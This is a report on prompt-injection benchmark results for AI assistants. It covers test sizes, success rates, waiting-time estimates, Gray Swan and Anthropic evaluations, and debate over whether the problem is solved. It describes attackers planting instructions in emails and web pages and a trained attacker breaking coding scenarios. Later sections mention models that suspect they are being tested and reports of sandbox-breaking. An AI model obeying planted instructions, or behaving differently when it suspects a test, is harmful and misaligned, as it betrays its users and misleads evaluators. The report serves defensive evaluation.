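Small tests give much weaker evidence that attacks rarely succeed. After 30 scenarios without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. To support a rate below 1 per cent, a company needs 299 scenarios without a successful attack. It can create some by varying the task, the sender and the wording, but 299 versions of the same email are closer to one scenario than to 299. Few deployers can run a test that large for every path, so they should save most of the testing for paths they cannot close.

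### From a success rate to a waiting time

Suppose an assistant encounters ten planted instructions a month. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, it would be taken over about once every 50 months. At 3.1 per cent, it would be taken over about once every three months. If an average takeover costs $500, the expected loss is $10 a month in the first case and $155 in the second.

These are averages, so the first takeover could come at any time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one takeover within a year is 21 per cent at the lower rate and 98 per cent at the higher one. A supplier that runs such an assistant for 500 customers would see about ten takeovers a month even at 0.2 per cent.

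Ten planted instructions a month is an assumption, and it affects the answer as much as the success rate does. At the rate Khodayari and Acharya found on the web, an assistant would have to open 1.24 million pages to encounter ten. An email assistant would encounter ten a month if a single attacker wrote to it every three days. The success rates may also be different in practice. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, so a prank on a random web page would probably succeed less often, while someone who has studied the company's assistant might succeed more often.

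### The same model, two months later

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that included new results for Opus 5 on an updated version of Gray Swan's benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The success rate against Opus 5 was 0.4 per cent for one attempt and 4.8 per cent within 15, about twice the July figures. In the waiting-time example, this doubling means one takeover every 25 months instead of every 50. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1 and 1.0 per cent. Within 15 attempts, the rate for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2 per cent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

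Opus 5 also did worse on the original coding test. Its per-attempt rate rose from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The likely reason is a separate safeguard in Anthropic's software, which screens requests for signs of hacking or biological misuse and passes some of those it blocks to an older model. The September tests were the first to include this step, and Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the coding requests sent to Opus 5. The software passed on none of the requests sent to Sonnet 5, which scored almost exactly as it had in July.

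The July figure was for a model, while the September figure was for something closer to the product. A deployer should check which of these a published rate covers, and should test its own assistant through the same service and settings that its users will have.

The largest change came from a better attacker. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives per-attempt rates for models with thinking on.

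| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Opus 5 was the second most resistant of the four models against the older attacker but the least resistant against the stronger one, which broke all 40 scenarios even with probes on. A company that had compared the models using the older attacker would have ranked them wrongly.

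The figure for Fable 5.1 again depends on which model answered. About 64 per cent of its requests went to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a response from that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a takeover. The screening had let these requests through, so their attacks may have been milder, and the result does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest.

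Anthropic calls the new coding test a useful stress test, not a forecast of expected attacks, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. That is a good reason not to use 90.93 per cent to predict real attacks. It does not justify returning to the July figure, which came from a less well-trained attacker that had also practised on the test scenarios.

The browser results were better. The revised test had 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 2.64 per cent against Fable 5.1. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against either model. The only success in that mode was against Fable 5, after the software had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

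### The newest results

Gray Swan's public tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, has the latest comparison, which uses a second version of the benchmark. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, within 15 attempts attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did slightly worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, did worst at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also downloadable.

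Anthropic therefore no longer has the clear lead it reported in July. Because the benchmark has changed, Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent does not mean it is weaker than Opus 5 was at 2.0 per cent. Neither news report gives separate prompt-injection figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2. The tracker has a page for each model it has measured, and a company choosing between current models should start with those pages rather than the July rankings.

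The choice of model matters a great deal for anyone hosting their own. An assistant running on Nemotron that encountered ten planted instructions a month would probably be taken over within its first few weeks unless other defences prevented it. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, as saying that companies that host their own model need one that is reasonably safe by default, because they have no developer's service around it to add safeguards.

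Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It also works for developers, as Anthropic's use of Shade shows, and developed 12 of the tracker's new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership did not bias the results in Nvidia's favor.

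Another outside test, *FrontierBreach*, comes from the security company PromptArmor. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on models from every provider it tested. It also describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5 per cent. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, just as developers have one in showing that they are not. Still, its long tasks are closer than short scenarios to an office assistant's work.

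Newer models also make tests harder to interpret because they more often suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that suspects a test might treat a strange email more warily than it would in real use, in which case the measured rate of successful attacks would be too low. Testers can reduce the problem by filling the test inbox with weeks of varied, routine correspondence and avoiding names like "Test User 1".

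### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The July results led some readers to think that prompt injection was nearly solved. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which it contrasted with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has a more cautious title. Anthropic claimed only that Opus 5 was its most robust Opus model so far, and said it was still strengthening its safeguards.

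There is a good case for optimism. Without safeguards, the browser rate fell from 31.5 to 3.70 per cent between one Opus model and the next. Auto mode then stopped everything that remained, and it did so again in September. To defeat it, an attacker has to get planted text past the probes and then a harmful action past the classifier. A company can also tolerate some takeovers, as it does some payment card fraud, if they become rare enough and each one can do little damage.

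OpenAI's comparison with scams points to the weakness in this argument. Scammers change their methods when the old ones stop working, and a success rate measured against last year's methods does not account for that. In the September coding test, for example, a better-trained attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent, though the model had not become weaker. Kolter likewise warns that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

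The two sides are partly discussing different tests. The optimists' best evidence is the browser result, but auto mode has not been tested in the browser against an attacker like the one that broke the coding scenarios. Testers developed the September browser attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer models. If the July attacks were developed the same way, both zero results show that auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model, which is useful protection against most of what is on the web today. They don't show what would happen if someone trained an attacker for months against Opus 5 with auto mode running.

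On this evidence, the pessimists are right that nobody has solved the problem, but deployers can now make a successful attack much less likely than they could a year ago, as the optimists say. Two kinds of result would strengthen the optimistic case. One is the outcome of a long public contest to attack the complete product, with large prizes and all safeguards on. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack earlier models in this way, but was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 in July. The other is a published figure for the share of harmless tasks that auto mode blocks in the same browser scenarios, since a safeguard can always reduce successful attacks to zero by blocking everything.
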